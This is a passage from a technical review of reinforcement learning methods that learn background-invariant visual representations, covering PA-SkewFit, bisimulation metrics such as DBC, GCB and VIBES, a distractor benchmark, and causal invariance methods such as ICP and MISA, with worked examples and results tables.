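During ordinary practice, the arm's actions depend on what the camera shows, so it may visit different states on different tables. Aligned sampling removes this difference by running the policy on one randomly chosen training table, recording the actions, and replaying them on every training table. If the puck starts in the same place and each push has a predictable result, the images at step t show the same state on all the tables, so the algorithm doesn't need to identify that state.

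These replays are a poor way to explore because the arm can't react to what happens, so PA-SkewFit uses them only to train the encoder. The policy learns from ordinary practice. Han and colleagues found that aligned data needed to make up only about 15% of what the agent collected. In their detailed settings, the share is one sixth for three of the tasks and one third for the door task. One sixth of the 900 exploration steps in a training epoch is 150, enough to replay one 50-step sequence on three tables.

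### Matching the batches

The encoder now has to give matching images the same vector. For this, PA-SkewFit uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. MMD passes every vector through a fixed function h, averages the results for each distribution, and measures the distance between the two averages. If h left the vectors unchanged, MMD would compare only the distributions' means and couldn't distinguish pucks at 0 and 10 cm from two pucks at 5 cm. PA-SkewFit's h computes 1,024 cosine waves with random frequencies and offsets, so the averages also reflect each distribution's shape.

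For a batch of B aligned images from each table, the loss is

L_MMD = average over e, e′ of ‖ (1/B) Σ_b h(Φ(xᵉ(s_b))) − (1/B) Σ_b h(Φ(xᵉ′(s_b))) ‖².

The images come in matching pairs, but the loss compares only the batch averages. Let d be the difference between the two h-values in one pair. If the pairs in a batch are independent draws, the expected loss for two tables is

(1/B) · 𝔼‖d‖² + (1 − 1/B) · ‖𝔼d‖².

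The second term is zero whenever the differences cancel out over the whole dataset. Only the first term penalises errors in individual pairs, and it shrinks as the batch grows.

The encoder from the previous section that swaps left and right on the white table shows the effect. Suppose h gives 1 for "left" and −1 for "right", and the puck is on each side half the time. Every oak–white pair differs by 2, so a loss that compared the pairs directly would be 4. The differences cancel on average, so the expected MMD loss is 4/B, or 0.125 with the B = 32 that Han and colleagues used. Without aligned sampling, the two batches would be unrelated, and the swapped encoder would have the same expected loss as a correct one.

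Proposition 5 states the general guarantee:

L_MMD ≥ u/(2B) · 𝔼‖Φ(xᵉ(s)) − Φ(xᵉ′(s))‖²,

where u is the least by which h scales squared distances. The extra factor of 2 allows for chance differences between the states that the same actions reach on two tables. With B = 32, the average squared misalignment can be as large as 64/u times the loss. A heavy weight on the loss can offset this dilution, and Han and colleagues used weights from 100 to 1,000. They did not test the obvious alternative of comparing the pairs directly.

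The guarantee has two further limits. First, cosines are bounded, so no positive u works for vectors that are arbitrarily far apart. Second, Proposition 5 controls only the average misalignment over the aligned data, whereas Proposition 2 requires a bound η that holds for every state. Han and colleagues chose the average because training against the worst case is unstable.

### Keeping different states apart

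A constant encoder would make the MMD loss zero. To discourage this, PA-SkewFit adds a difference loss,

L_DIFF = −average of ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x̃)‖²,

where x and x̃ are random images from the same table. Minimising it spreads the vectors out.

However, the difference loss rewards overall spread and does not ensure that every two states get different vectors. Suppose there are four puck positions and the encoder outputs one number between 0 and 3. Outputs of 0, 1, 2 and 3 have an average squared distance of 2.5, while outputs of 0, 0, 3 and 3 have an average of 4.5. The difference loss therefore favours the encoder that gives the same output to two different positions. The reconstruction loss counteracts this, because a decoder can't draw the puck in the right place if two positions share a vector. The autoencoder also pulls the vectors towards a standard normal distribution, which keeps them from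 spreading without limit. Han and colleagues likewise credit the difference and reconstruction losses together with keeping states apart.

### Telling the decoder which table to draw

The reconstruction loss also works against alignment, because it encourages the encoder to record the table's texture. PA-SkewFit resolves this conflict by giving the decoder the index of the training environment as an extra input. The decoder can then store each table's appearance in its weights, and the vector needs to encode only the positions of the arm and puck. The encoder receives no index, so the agent can still use it on a new table.

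PA-SkewFit needs backgrounds that stay still during training, although they may move in the test, because an index identifies a table but not a frame of a video. If a video played behind the arm during training, the encoder would again have to record the background for the decoder to reproduce it, and it could also lower the difference loss by recording the frame instead of the puck. Han and colleagues suggest learning two separate representations to avoid this restriction.

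The extra input also allows a check of whether the vector holds only the state. If it does, changing the index should change the table in the decoder's picture but not the puck's position. Han and colleagues report that this happened in all four of their tasks, which is good evidence of alignment on the training tables.

### The experiments

The tests used a simulated Sawyer, a robot arm with seven joints. The arm moves its gripper to a target position in Reach, opens a door to a target angle in Door, pushes a puck in Push, and lifts an object to a target position in Pickup. Each agent trained in three environments with still backgrounds and was then tested in unseen ones, some with video backgrounds. Push varied only the table texture, Pickup varied the background, and Reach and Door varied both backgrounds and surface textures. Han and colleagues ran each method seven times per task from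 different random starts.

They compared PA-SkewFit with four alternatives:

- Plain Skew-Fit, trained on the same three environments.
- Skew-Fit with RAD, a data augmentation method. Random cropping worked best of the four augmentations they tried.
- MISA, the method from Zhang and colleagues' work on Block MDPs.
- DBC, which like MISA is based on bisimulation, the idea of grouping states that give the same rewards and lead to equivalent states.

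The last two methods had an advantage because their reward was the true distance to the goal. An "oracle" version of Skew-Fit, trained on a single environment, indicates how well the agent can do when the background never changes. The table gives the average final error, where lower is better, and its standard deviation. The last two columns are for training environments and the others are for unseen ones.

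| Task (error measured) | Skew-Fit | Skew-Fit + RAD | MISA | DBC | PA-SkewFit | PA-SkewFit, in training | Oracle Skew-Fit, in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach (hand distance) | 0.111 ± 0.010 | 0.105 ± 0.010 | 0.239 ± 0.014 | 0.185 ± 0.037 | 0.076 ± 0.005 | 0.067 ± 0.005 | 0.055 ± 0.010 |
| Door (angle) | 0.194 ± 0.018 | 0.162 ± 0.030 | 0.255 ± 0.027 | 0.320 ± 0.033 | 0.106 ± 0.015 | 0.058 ± 0.074 | 0.057 ± 0.012 |
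| Push (puck distance) | 0.086 ± 0.004 | 0.082 ± 0.008 | 0.099 ± 0.006 | 0.095 ± 0.006 | 0.069 ± 0.005 | 0.060 ± 0.005 | 0.054 ± 0.006 |
| Pickup (object distance) | 0.037 ± 0.006 | 0.040 ± 0.004 | 0.043 ± 0.004 | 0.045 ± 0.002 | 0.028 ± 0.004 | 0.020 ± 0.008 | 0.020 ± 0.006 |

PA-SkewFit had the lowest test error in every task. It beat the best alternative by more than three standard errors each time, so its lead is unlikely to come from lucky random starts. (The training deviation of 0.074 for Door looks like a misprint for 0.0074, since the test results vary far less.) The two bisimulation methods did worse than plain Skew-Fit in every task. Han and colleagues attribute this to the methods' need for a separate representation for every goal.

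How large the improvement is depends on what it is measured against.

| PA-SkewFit's improvement on unseen environments | Reach | Door | Push | Pickup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in error compared with Skew-Fit | 32% | 45% | 20% | 24% |
| Fall in error compared with the best alternative | 28% | 35% | 16% | 24% |
| Share of the gap between Skew-Fit and the oracle that it closes | 63% | 64% | 53% | 53% |

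The last row subtracts the error that remains even on a familiar background. In Reach, for example, PA-SkewFit reduces the error by 0.035, out of a gap of 0.056 between Skew-Fit and the oracle. Han and colleagues report in their abstract that PA-SkewFit improves on the baselines by 50%. That figure fits the share of the gap closed, which they put at around 40% to 65% in the main text. It does not fit the reduction in the error itself, which is less than 50% in every task compared with Skew-Fit and averages 38% across all four alternatives and all four tasks.

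The share of the gap closed is a reasonable measure, but it depends on the oracle, whose results come from training environments. If moving backgrounds make a task harder even for an agent trained on them, the lowest achievable error on the test environments is higher than the oracle's, and PA-SkewFit closes more of the true gap than the table shows.

With PA-SkewFit, the door ended up 6.1° from its target angle on average, compared with 11.1° for Skew-Fit and 3.3° for the oracle. The Push result is less impressive. Pong and colleagues' version of the task spreads the targets evenly over an area of 30 by 20 cm. If Han and colleagues kept that area, measured distances in metres and started the puck at the centre of the area, an arm that never touched the puck would leave it 9.7 cm from the target on average. Skew-Fit's average of 8.6 cm on new tables would then be only slightly better. PA-SkewFit's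 average is 6.9 cm, but even the oracle's is 5.4 cm, so the task leaves little room to tell good methods apart.

PA-SkewFit also did worse in unseen environments than in its training environments, with error 13% higher in Reach, 15% in Push, 40% in Pickup and 83% in Door. The alignment learned in training transferred only partly, and least well in Door, where the method improved most over Skew-Fit.

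### Which parts of the method matter

Han and colleagues removed parts of PA-SkewFit and measured both the task error and the latent error rate, which is how far a change of environment moves a state's vector relative to the vector's length. In unseen Door environments, the versions ranked in the same order on both measures. The full method did best, followed by the version without the difference loss, then the version without either new loss (Skew-Fit with the new decoder). Plain Skew-Fit and the version without aligned sampling did worst.

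The new decoder therefore helps on its own, probably because the encoder no longer has to represent the texture. Adding the MMD loss brought the latent error rate close to zero on the training environments and lowered it considerably on unseen ones. Without that loss, the error rate stayed high even on the training environments, as it did for plain Skew-Fit.

Aligned sampling was essential. Without it, the method mixed up states and learned poorly even in training. Plain Skew-Fit at least learned its training environments well, so a badly chosen alignment loss can be worse than none.

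Reach and Push gave similar results to Door. In Pickup, however, the version without the difference loss did marginally better on unseen environments than the full method. The latent error rate was also relatively high in Pickup, and Han and colleagues suggest that the task's outcomes may be more random. If the same actions leave the object in different places, the aligned images no longer match. Even a perfect encoder would then have a positive MMD loss, which training could reduce by making the encodings of nearby positions less distinct.

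Han and colleagues conclude that better alignment improves test performance. The ablations support this, since most versions did equally well in training and differed only in unseen environments. The five versions also rank in the same order on alignment and test performance, but each change to the losses may affect the encoder in other ways that could explain the test results.

The latent error rate is also an imperfect measure of alignment. A constant encoder scores a perfect 0, and the rate depends on how far the vectors lie from the origin. In the earlier example with the oak and white tables, the vectors (10, 26) and (10, 2) gave a rate of 0.86. Adding 100 to the first number in every vector would lower it to 0.21 without changing how much the encoder confuses the tables. Dividing by the typical distance between *different* states would avoid both problems.

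### What the method needs

PA-SkewFit works only if a replayed sequence of actions leads to the same states on every training table. The arm and the puck must therefore return to the same starting positions before each replay. Han and colleagues reset their simulated door after every episode, but Pong and colleagues' real robot learned without resets. The outcome of each action must also be nearly certain, or the replays drift apart over 50 steps.

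The tables must also share the same physics, which real surfaces such as felt and varnished wood don't. The replayed images there would show the puck in two different places, and the MMD loss would train the encoder to treat them as the same place. The user also has to label each image with its training environment and keep the backgrounds still.

These requirements are easy to meet in a simulator, but a simulator can also redraw any state with a new texture, which gives exact pairs of images without replaying anything. Aligned sampling is most useful where nobody has access to the state, as on a real robot, but its requirements are hardest to meet there. Han and colleagues tested it only in simulation.

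The released code includes scripts for all four tasks and refers to six to nine runs per task, whereas the paper gives seven. Later research on goal-conditioned agents, including *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022), cites the work, but no independent replication or direct extension of PA-SkewFit appears to have been published.

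## Why do bisimulation methods struggle with many goals and with distractors?

PA-SkewFit finds matching images by replaying the same actions on every training table. Bisimulation methods need neither replays nor environment labels, because they compare images by what happens next. Two images are equivalent if every action gives the same reward in both and leads to equivalent images. A table's texture affects neither the reward nor the puck, so these methods should ignore it.

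### The bisimulation metric

Equivalence is all or nothing, and a tiny difference in reward is enough to break it. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup therefore defined a graded version in 2004, the bisimulation metric. With the usual weights, as Luo and colleagues give it, the distance between images x₁ and x₂ is

d(x₁, x₂) = maxₐ [ |R(x₁, a) − R(x₂, a)| + γ · W(P(· | x₁, a), P(· | x₂, a)) ].

The first term compares the immediate rewards. The second compares the possible next images using the Wasserstein distance W, which pairs the outcomes of one image with those of the other so that the average distance within pairs is as small as possible. W uses d to measure the distance within each pair, so the definition of d is circular. To compute d, we can start with every distance at 0 and apply the formula repeatedly until the values settle.

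Take the two-position puck from earlier, with the goal on the right, a reward of 1 for each step the puck spends there, and γ = 0.99.

| Times applied | Left on oak and left on white | Left on oak and right on either table |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.99 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.97 |
| Limit | 0 | 100 |

The two images of the left position earn the same reward, and either action moves both pucks to the same side, so the distance between the images stays at 0. When the pucks start on opposite sides, applying the same action to both keeps them on opposite sides, and the difference in reward recurs at every step.

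Luo and colleagues prove that any two images of the same state have distance zero in an exogenous Block MDP whose reward ignores the noise. If outcomes are random, their proof pairs the next images so that both images in each pair show the same state.

The result also covers the unseen blue table, so an encoder that reproduced the metric there would give every image of a state the same vector. But the agent has no rewards or transitions from the blue table, so it can fit the metric only to training images. As with alignment, the loss doesn't determine how the encoder maps images of the blue table.

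### How Deep Bisimulation for Control approximates it

Taking the maximum over all actions is impractical when actions are continuous. It also exaggerates differences. In the example, the best return is 99 from the left and 100 from the right, yet the metric puts the two positions 100 apart. An on-policy metric avoids both problems by comparing only what the current policy π does:

d^π(x₁, x₂) = |R^π(x₁) − R^π(x₂)| + γ · W(P^π(· | x₁), P^π(· | x₂)),

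where R^π and P^π average over the policy's actions. The optimal policy moves the left puck and leaves the right one alone, so both are on the right after one step and the distance is 1.

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, used such a metric in Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC). The agent acts, stores its experience, draws a batch of recorded steps and pairs each step with another from a shuffled copy of the batch. It then trains the encoder to minimise

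J = ( ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ · W₂(P̂(· | zᵢ, aᵢ), P̂(· | zⱼ, aⱼ)) )².

The distance between two vectors should equal the difference in reward plus the discounted distance between the predicted next vectors. The model P̂ predicts a Gaussian for each step because the distance W₂ between two Gaussians has a simple formula. Its square is the squared distance between their means plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. Training treats the predictions as fixed targets. DBC has no decoder, so the encoder gets no training signal to record the table. DBC learns its policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and SAC's value function also trains the encoder.

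This loss departs from the on-policy metric in several ways. The stored steps come from earlier policies, and the learned model makes errors. The loss also compares two recorded rewards where the metric compares two averages. Suppose the policy picks at random between an action that earns 0 and one that earns 1. Two images of the same state have the same average reward, but the recorded rewards differ half of the time, so the loss pushes the images 0.5 apart on average. RAP, a later method, corrects this by subtracting variances:

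(difference in average reward)² = 𝔼(r₁ − r₂)² − Var(r₁) − Var(r₂),

which here gives 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

Researchers still use the basic method. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) starts from the same on-policy metric and describes the same squared-error fit as the typical way to learn it.

### Why on-policy metrics lose the guarantee

The on-policy metric assigns zero distance to two images of the same state if the policy acts the same way on both, but the distance can be positive if the policy reacts to the background. Luo and colleagues show that this can happen even when the policy is optimal, because two actions may be equally good in the long run but yield rewards at different times.

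Suppose one push gives a reward of 0.99 immediately, another gives a reward of 1 a step later, and the task ends after either reward. With γ = 0.99, both pushes have a discounted return of 0.99, so an optimal policy can take the immediate reward on the oak table and the delayed one on the white table. The on-policy distance between the two images is then 0.99 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.98. The exact metric gives 0 because it compares the same action on both tables.

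This can reinforce the policy's reliance on the background. Once the policy acts differently on the oak and white tables, training with the metric may make the encoder represent them differently, which preserves the information the policy needs to keep doing so. The guarantee holds only for a policy that already ignores the background, but the method is supposed to produce such a policy.

### One metric for every goal

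Han and colleagues object that bisimulation depends on the reward. Each goal has its own reward and therefore its own metric, and learning a separate encoder for every possible goal image is impractical.

Suppose a puck lies at one of five positions in a row, each push moves it one position, and the agent receives a reward of 1 when the puck reaches the goal, which ends the task. Under the optimal policy, the on-policy distance between positions 2 and 4 is 0 if the goal is position 3, since both are one push away. If the goal is position 5, position 2 is three pushes away and position 4 is one, so the distance is 1 + 0.99² = 1.98 with a discount factor of 0.99. An encoder that doesn't receive the goal can't match both distances.

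The value of 0 is itself a problem, because an encoder that fits the metric perfectly gives positions 2 and 4 the same vector, although the agent has to push right from 2 and left from 4. The exact metric separates them because pushing right brings only one of the pucks to the goal. Goal reaching offers many exceptions to the argument by Zhang, McAllister and colleagues that states close together under their metric are more likely to share optimal actions. For example, if the reward is minus the distance to the target and the arm moves straight towards it, all hand positions at the same distance earn the same rewards but require different movements. In practice, training the value function works against merging such states, so its loss conflicts with the metric loss.

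Sparse rewards make the problem worse. If no recorded step has reached the goal, every reward is 0, and an encoder that gives all images the same vector makes the DBC loss zero. Even after some successes, the metric measures similarity only crudely. In tasks like the puck example, two states that are m and n pushes from the goal are γ^(m−1) + γ^(n−1) apart whenever m and n differ. A state 49 pushes away and one 50 pushes away are therefore 1.23 apart, although their values differ by only 0.006.

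Han and colleagues add that the reward must not change with the environment, but Skew-Fit's reward does. In the earlier example with the oak goal photograph, switching from the oak table to the white one lowered the reward by 16, so even the exact metric would put those two images of the same state at least 16 apart.

DBC did worse than plain Skew-Fit even though its reward was the true distance to the goal, so sparse or corrupted rewards can't explain the result. Han and colleagues hypothesize that the number of goals is the cause, but they report no single-goal experiment to test this.

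### Treating a state and a goal as one task

A year later, Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues proposed a way round the objection in *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. Their goal-conditioned bisimulation (GCB) compares pairs, each consisting of a state and a goal. Formally, the goal becomes part of the state, so one reward function and one metric cover every goal. An encoder φ(s, g) learns this metric by minimising

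L_φ = ( ‖φ(sᵢ, gᵢ) − φ(sⱼ, gⱼ)‖₁ − |rᵢ − rⱼ| − γ ‖φ(sᵢ′, gᵢ) − φ(sⱼ′, gⱼ)‖₂ )².

This is the DBC loss with recorded next images in place of a learned model, which made training more stable. A further encoder, ψ, takes one image at a time and learns to express each task as a difference between two vectors:

L_ψ = ‖ (φ(s, g) − φ(g, g)) − (ψ(g) − ψ(s)) ‖².

The subtraction allows analogies. A user can show the agent images of one drawer before and after it is closed, and the agent then closes a different drawer.

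The two losses can't both reach zero in the five-position example. Moving from 2 to 3 and from 4 to 3 each take one push, so φ gives both tasks the same vector, and L_ψ then requires ψ(2) = ψ(4). But then the tasks "2 to 5" and "4 to 5" would also need the same φ vector, although the metric puts them 1.98 apart, so training can only reach a compromise between the losses. The underlying limitation, which Hansen-Estruch and colleagues acknowledge, is that the number of steps to completion largely determines how similar two tasks are.

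The GCB experiments used a simulated arm that opens and closes a drawer or presses a button. Drawers varied in position, orientation and colour, and up to four irrelevant objects lay nearby. All methods learned from 50,000 recorded steps of a noisy expert that succeeded in about 80% of its attempts. The table gives average success rates over five runs. GC-DBC uses φ alone, which amounts to DBC with goals added.

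| Method | Drawer | Drawer, with video | Button and drawer | Button and drawer, with video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCB | 0.533 | 0.448 | 0.440 | 0.322 |
| GC-DBC | 0.269 | 0.261 | 0.358 | 0.255 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.463 | 0.261 | 0.522 | 0.115 |
| Best of the eight alternatives | 0.483 | 0.283 | 0.522 | 0.255 |

Adding a video background cut GCB's success by 16% on the drawer task and 27% on the button-and-drawer task, while the autoencoder's success fell by 44% and 78%. GCB also beat GC-DBC throughout, perhaps because φ alone can't show which way to push. When the goal was given as an analogy, GCB succeeded in 40% of trials without video and 30% with it, compared with at most 28% and 15% for the other methods.

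So a bisimulation method can handle many goals, but the experiments avoid several difficulties that Han and colleagues describe. The reward came from the true positions of the drawer and the button, so the background couldn't corrupt it. The expert data contained plenty of successes, so sparse rewards mattered less. The test scenes were unseen but came from the same distribution as the training scenes, which is an easier test than a new kind of background. GCB's metric is also on-policy, so it guarantees invariance only if the policy already ignores the background. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues did not compare GCB with PA-SkewFit.

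### Does the metric itself remove distractors?

Luo and colleagues ran the largest test of this question in 2025. They compared five metric-learning methods with two baselines on simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of tasks scored from 0 to 1,000. None of the tasks used goal images, so the results apply to distractors but not to the problem of many goals.

One baseline was plain SAC. The other, DeepMDP, adds two losses that involve no distances between states. In the reward-prediction loss, a small network predicts the reward from the current vector and action. In the self-prediction loss, another network predicts the next vector:

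J_reward = (R̂(φ(x), a) − r)²,  J_self = −log P̂(φ(x′) | φ(x), a).

Four of the five metric methods also use at least one of these losses, so a good result for them may not come from the metric.

| Method | How it compares next states | Additional losses |
|---|---|---|
| DBC | Predicted bell curves | Reward and self-prediction |
| DBC-normed | Predicted bell curves, with a cap on vector length | Reward and self-prediction |
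| RAP | Predicted bell curves, with the variance correction | Reward and self-prediction |
| MICo | Recorded next images | None |
| SimSR | Sampled predictions, with all vectors scaled to length 1 | Self-prediction |

The study covered 370 combinations of task and distraction. In 230 of them, the agent received the robot's joint positions and velocities mixed with random numbers. In the other 140, it received images with still pictures, videos, random noise or nothing behind the robot. The background made up 93% to nearly 100% of each image.

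#### The denoising factor

Earlier studies had mostly reported returns, which don't show whether the encoder ignores the distraction. Luo and colleagues therefore introduced the denoising factor:

DF = (Neg − Pos) / (Neg + Pos).

Pos is the average distance between the vectors of two observations that show the same state with different noise. Neg is the average distance between the vectors of two observations drawn at random from those the policy encounters. A DF of 1 means noise has no effect on the vector, and a DF of 0 means two observations of the same state are, on average, as far apart as two random observations.

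For example, suppose the encoder outputs the puck's position, either 0 or 10, and a number for the table, either 2 or 26, with all combinations equally likely. Two images of the same state are either 0 or 24 apart, so Pos is 12. Two random images are 0, 10, 24 or 26 apart, so Neg is 15, and DF is 3/27, or 0.11. An encoder that kept only the puck's position would score 1, and one that kept only the table would score 0.

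Unlike Han and colleagues' latent error rate, this measure doesn't change if we add a constant to every vector. But it measures only how well an encoder removes noise. An encoder that recorded only whether the puck was in the left half of the table would also score 1, although it would be useless for precise pushing.

#### What the benchmark found

DBC came last. SimSR did best on most of the numerical tasks and RAP on most of the image tasks. SAC and DeepMDP, which earlier work had often left out, were strong on both. RAP's success is weak evidence for metric learning. Its distance is the average squared length of two vectors plus their angle times a weight β, and the published settings use β = 10⁻⁶, which Luo and colleagues note almost disables the metric.

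Greyscale video, the usual test in this line of research, was not much harder than a clean background for SAC and DeepMDP, so performing well on it is weak evidence that a method resists distraction. Independent random noise in every background pixel was the hardest image setting.

Much of SimSR's lead on the numerical tasks came from its other components, since removing self-prediction sharply reduced its performance. Luo and colleagues also tried layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard mean and spread, on six tasks with heavy noise. The table shows their results averaged over those tasks.

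| Method | Score without layer normalisation | Score with it |
|---|---|---|
| SimSR | 776 | 772 |
| DeepMDP | 364 | 790 |
| DBC-normed | 520 | 570 |
| SAC | 435 | 546 |
| MICo | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | 399 | 491 |
| DBC | 226 | 312 |

With this one change, DeepMDP matched SimSR without any metric. SimSR gained nothing, probably because it already normalises its vectors.

#### Testing the metric loss alone

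An agent's encoder normally learns from several losses at once, and a better policy also collects different data. To isolate the effect of the metric loss, Luo and colleagues let a SAC agent collect the data and trained a second encoder on it with that loss alone. The second encoder did not affect the agent's behaviour, so every method learned from data collected in the same way.

The metric loss removed some noise, but less than self-prediction alone did. Layer normalisation helped the self-predicting encoder considerably and the metric encoders only modestly. Adding a metric loss to self-prediction generally didn't improve the denoising factor.

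MICo's factor stayed low because MICo, by definition, draws the two next states independently, whereas the Wasserstein distance pairs similar outcomes. If a push sends the puck left or right with equal probability, two independent draws from the same state differ half the time, so MICo gives a positive distance even between a state and itself.

The main results of this test come from six numerical tasks rather than image-based ones. Luo and colleagues also left out some parts of the original methods, such as DBC-normed's action-prediction loss, to isolate the metric's effect. They found that these approximations of the metric add little to self-prediction and normalisation, but did not establish whether a more accurate approximation would add more.

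#### Unseen backgrounds

Most of the benchmark used the same distractions in training and testing. A separate set of 56 combinations used new test backgrounds from 90 video clips held out of training.

All seven methods struggled when the background was a still picture. Each agent had trained on a single picture, so it never saw the same state against two backgrounds. Even a perfectly fitted metric loss then does not train the encoder to ignore the picture. Agents trained on videos did better, having seen each state against many frames. Their performance dropped more on new colour videos than on new greyscale ones, where even SAC's dropped little. SAC and DeepMDP were again competitive with the metric methods.

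### Bisimulation without a metric

Freed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation*, abandon distances and aim for the equivalence relation directly. Their method, VIBES, trains the encoder to maximise the average of

Σₜ log [ p(zₜ | zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) / p\*(zₜ | full history) ] + log p(rₜ | zₜ, aₜ).

The last term favors vectors that predict the reward. The fraction compares two predictions of the next vector, one from the current vector and action, and one from a second network given all the agent's past observations and actions. If the second network predicts better, the encoder has discarded information needed to predict the next vector.

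On six tasks with moving cameras, changing robot colours and unseen background videos, VIBES scored 701 on average and DBC scored 68. HRSSM, another bisimulation-based method, reached 599, so not all bisimulation methods do as badly as DBC. Without the rival network, VIBES still scored 606, more than any earlier method in the comparison. That version keeps only reward prediction, self-prediction and a restricted vector, which fits Luo and colleagues' findings.

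Freed and colleagues also state that their theorems don't imply that the encoder discards distractors. An encoder that kept the entire history would predict just as well. The pressure to forget comes from restricting the encoder's output to a fixed-length vector with a little added noise, and the theory doesn't cover this restriction.

Ignoring the background didn't always raise returns. In a simulated cube-lifting task with 88 indoor scenes as backgrounds, the researchers compared each image with those whose vectors were closest to its own. With VIBES, 8% of these neighbours shared the original image's scene, compared with 41% for DreamerV3, an agent that learns partly by reconstructing images. The figure would be about 1% for an encoder unaffected by the scene. Yet the two agents' returns did not differ significantly, although DreamerV3 used about three times as many parameters. The scenes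 came from the same pool throughout, so this doesn't show how either agent would perform with new scenes.

VIBES made its largest gain over earlier methods in a task where an arm has to reach a randomly placed target. It scored 930, while the best earlier method scored 598. Freed and colleagues suggest that many encoders leave out the target because the arm can't move it, whereas an encoder that has to predict reward must keep it. The target is visible in the image, so a single reward function covers every position. When the reward function itself changes, VIBES has to learn its representation again, because it may have discarded information the new task needs. Freed and colleagues did not test VIBES with goals given as separate photographs.

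## Can causal invariance across environments remove the spurious features?

Unlike bisimulation methods, causal methods use the information about which table each image comes from. They keep the features that predict the outcome in the same way on every training table and drop the rest. The reasoning is that a cause has the same effect everywhere, while a coincidental correlation usually changes from table to table.

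### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen turned this idea into an algorithm, invariant causal prediction (ICP), in 2016. Suppose we measure the puck's position, the push, and the position of the puck's shadow, and want to predict where the push will leave the puck. The lamp hangs at a different angle over each table, so the shadow falls 2 cm to the left of the puck on oak and 5 cm to the left on white. The typical positions and pushes also differ between the tables. "Position plus push" gives the right answer on both tables, but "shadow plus push plus 2 cm" is right on oak and 3 cm off on white.

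ICP tries every subset of the measurements. It rejects a subset if the best prediction rule based on it differs between environments by more than chance would explain. It returns the measurements that all the remaining subsets share. In the example, the subset of position and push remains, and so does the full set of three, so ICP returns position and push. If both lamps hung at the same angle, the subset of shadow and push would remain too. ICP would then return only push, because the data could not show whether position or shadow mattered.

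### Tracing the causes of the reward

Zhang and colleagues applied ICP to the multi-environment Block MDP. An agent needs more than the direct causes of its reward, because it tries to maximise return, which depends on later rewards too. In CartPole, a standard task in which a cart balances a pole, the cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the reward, but predicting the return also requires their velocities. The algorithm therefore works backwards:

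1. Run ICP with the reward as the outcome, and keep the variables it returns.
2. For each variable kept, run ICP again with that variable's next value as the outcome.
3. Stop when no new variables turn up.

The algorithm returns the set of causal ancestors of the reward. Zhang and colleagues prove that this set is a model-irrelevance state abstraction, meaning that any two observations that agree on these variables are equivalent under bisimulation. The algorithm reaches this equivalence by selecting variables instead of learning distances. The proof requires the environments to differ only in variables outside the set, since otherwise they would not share dynamics.

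Selecting variables also avoids some of the trouble bisimulation metrics have with many goals. In the pushing task, the reward for every goal depends on the puck's position, which depends on the gripper's. The same variables therefore work for all goals, even though the distances between states change from goal to goal.

However, the algorithm assumes linear relationships, and the number of subsets doubles with each added variable. Ten variables have 1,024 subsets, and the pixels of a 10-by-10 image have about 10³⁰. Pixels are also poor candidates for causes, because the same pixel can show the puck at one moment and the table at the next.

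A spurious variable must also vary across the training environments for the method to remove it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a variable that is constant in every training environment. Adding it to the correct set of variables changes nothing in training, so the agent can't learn from the data to drop it. If the variable later takes a new value, a model that gives it any weight makes errors. The pixel that was black in every training image, from the earlier discussion of representation shift, is one such variable.

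### MISA: learning the variables from images

For images, Zhang and colleagues replaced the search with a set of neural networks, which they call MISA after the abstraction it is meant to learn. One encoder, φ, is shared by all environments and should capture the state. Each environment also has its own encoder, ψ, for everything else. Separate models predict the next value of each vector, and a decoder combines the two predictions into a picture of the next image. Another network predicts the reward from φ alone. Finally, a classifier C tries to tell from φ which environment an image came from. The encoder minimises

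J = J_D + α_R · J_R − α_C · H(C(φ)),

where J_D is the error in the predicted image, J_R is the error in the predicted reward, and H is the entropy of the classifier's guess. With three training tables, H is 0 when the classifier is certain and ln 3, or about 1.1, when it can't tell the tables apart.

This loss keeps little of ICP's test. The models that predict the next state and the reward have to work in every training environment, but no step checks whether a particular feature's relation to the outcome is stable. The classifier term pushes φ towards the same distribution on every table, so φ can mix up states if the agent visits them unequally, as in the earlier 80% and 20% example.

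Zhang and colleagues also bound the error of the learned model. For any policy whose value changes by at most L per unit change in the vector,

|Q(x, a) − Q̄(φ(x), a)| ≤ (J_R^∞ + γ · L · J_D^∞) / (1 − γ).

Here Q̄ is the value the learned model predicts, and J_R^∞ and J_D^∞ are the model's largest errors, over all images and actions, in predicting the reward and the next vector. If both are 0.01, L is 1 and γ is 0.99, the predicted value is off by at most 1.99. Values can reach 100 when each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so this bound is informative.

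But "all images" includes those of the new table. More images of oak and white tables put no limit on the model's worst error on a blue one, although Zhang and colleagues argue that the bound improves with the total number of samples, so an agent can manage with few environments. Their other bound explicitly accounts for the difference between environments. It states that the model's prediction error in a new environment is at most its training error plus 2L times the Wasserstein distance between the vectors from the old and new environments, where L now measures how fast the dynamics change with the vector.

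#### What the experiments tested

The experiments use inputs ranging from short lists of numbers to images. The simplest experiment has three variables, one of which, x₃, is a noisy copy of the previous x₂ and affects nothing. After training in three environments, the linear algorithm kept x₁ and x₂ and dropped x₃. When the researchers set x₃ to new values, a predictor based on x₁ and x₂ had no generalisation error. An ordinary least-squares predictor that used all three variables had a large error, because even a weight of 0.01 on x₃ shifts the prediction by 10 if x₃ is set to 1,000.

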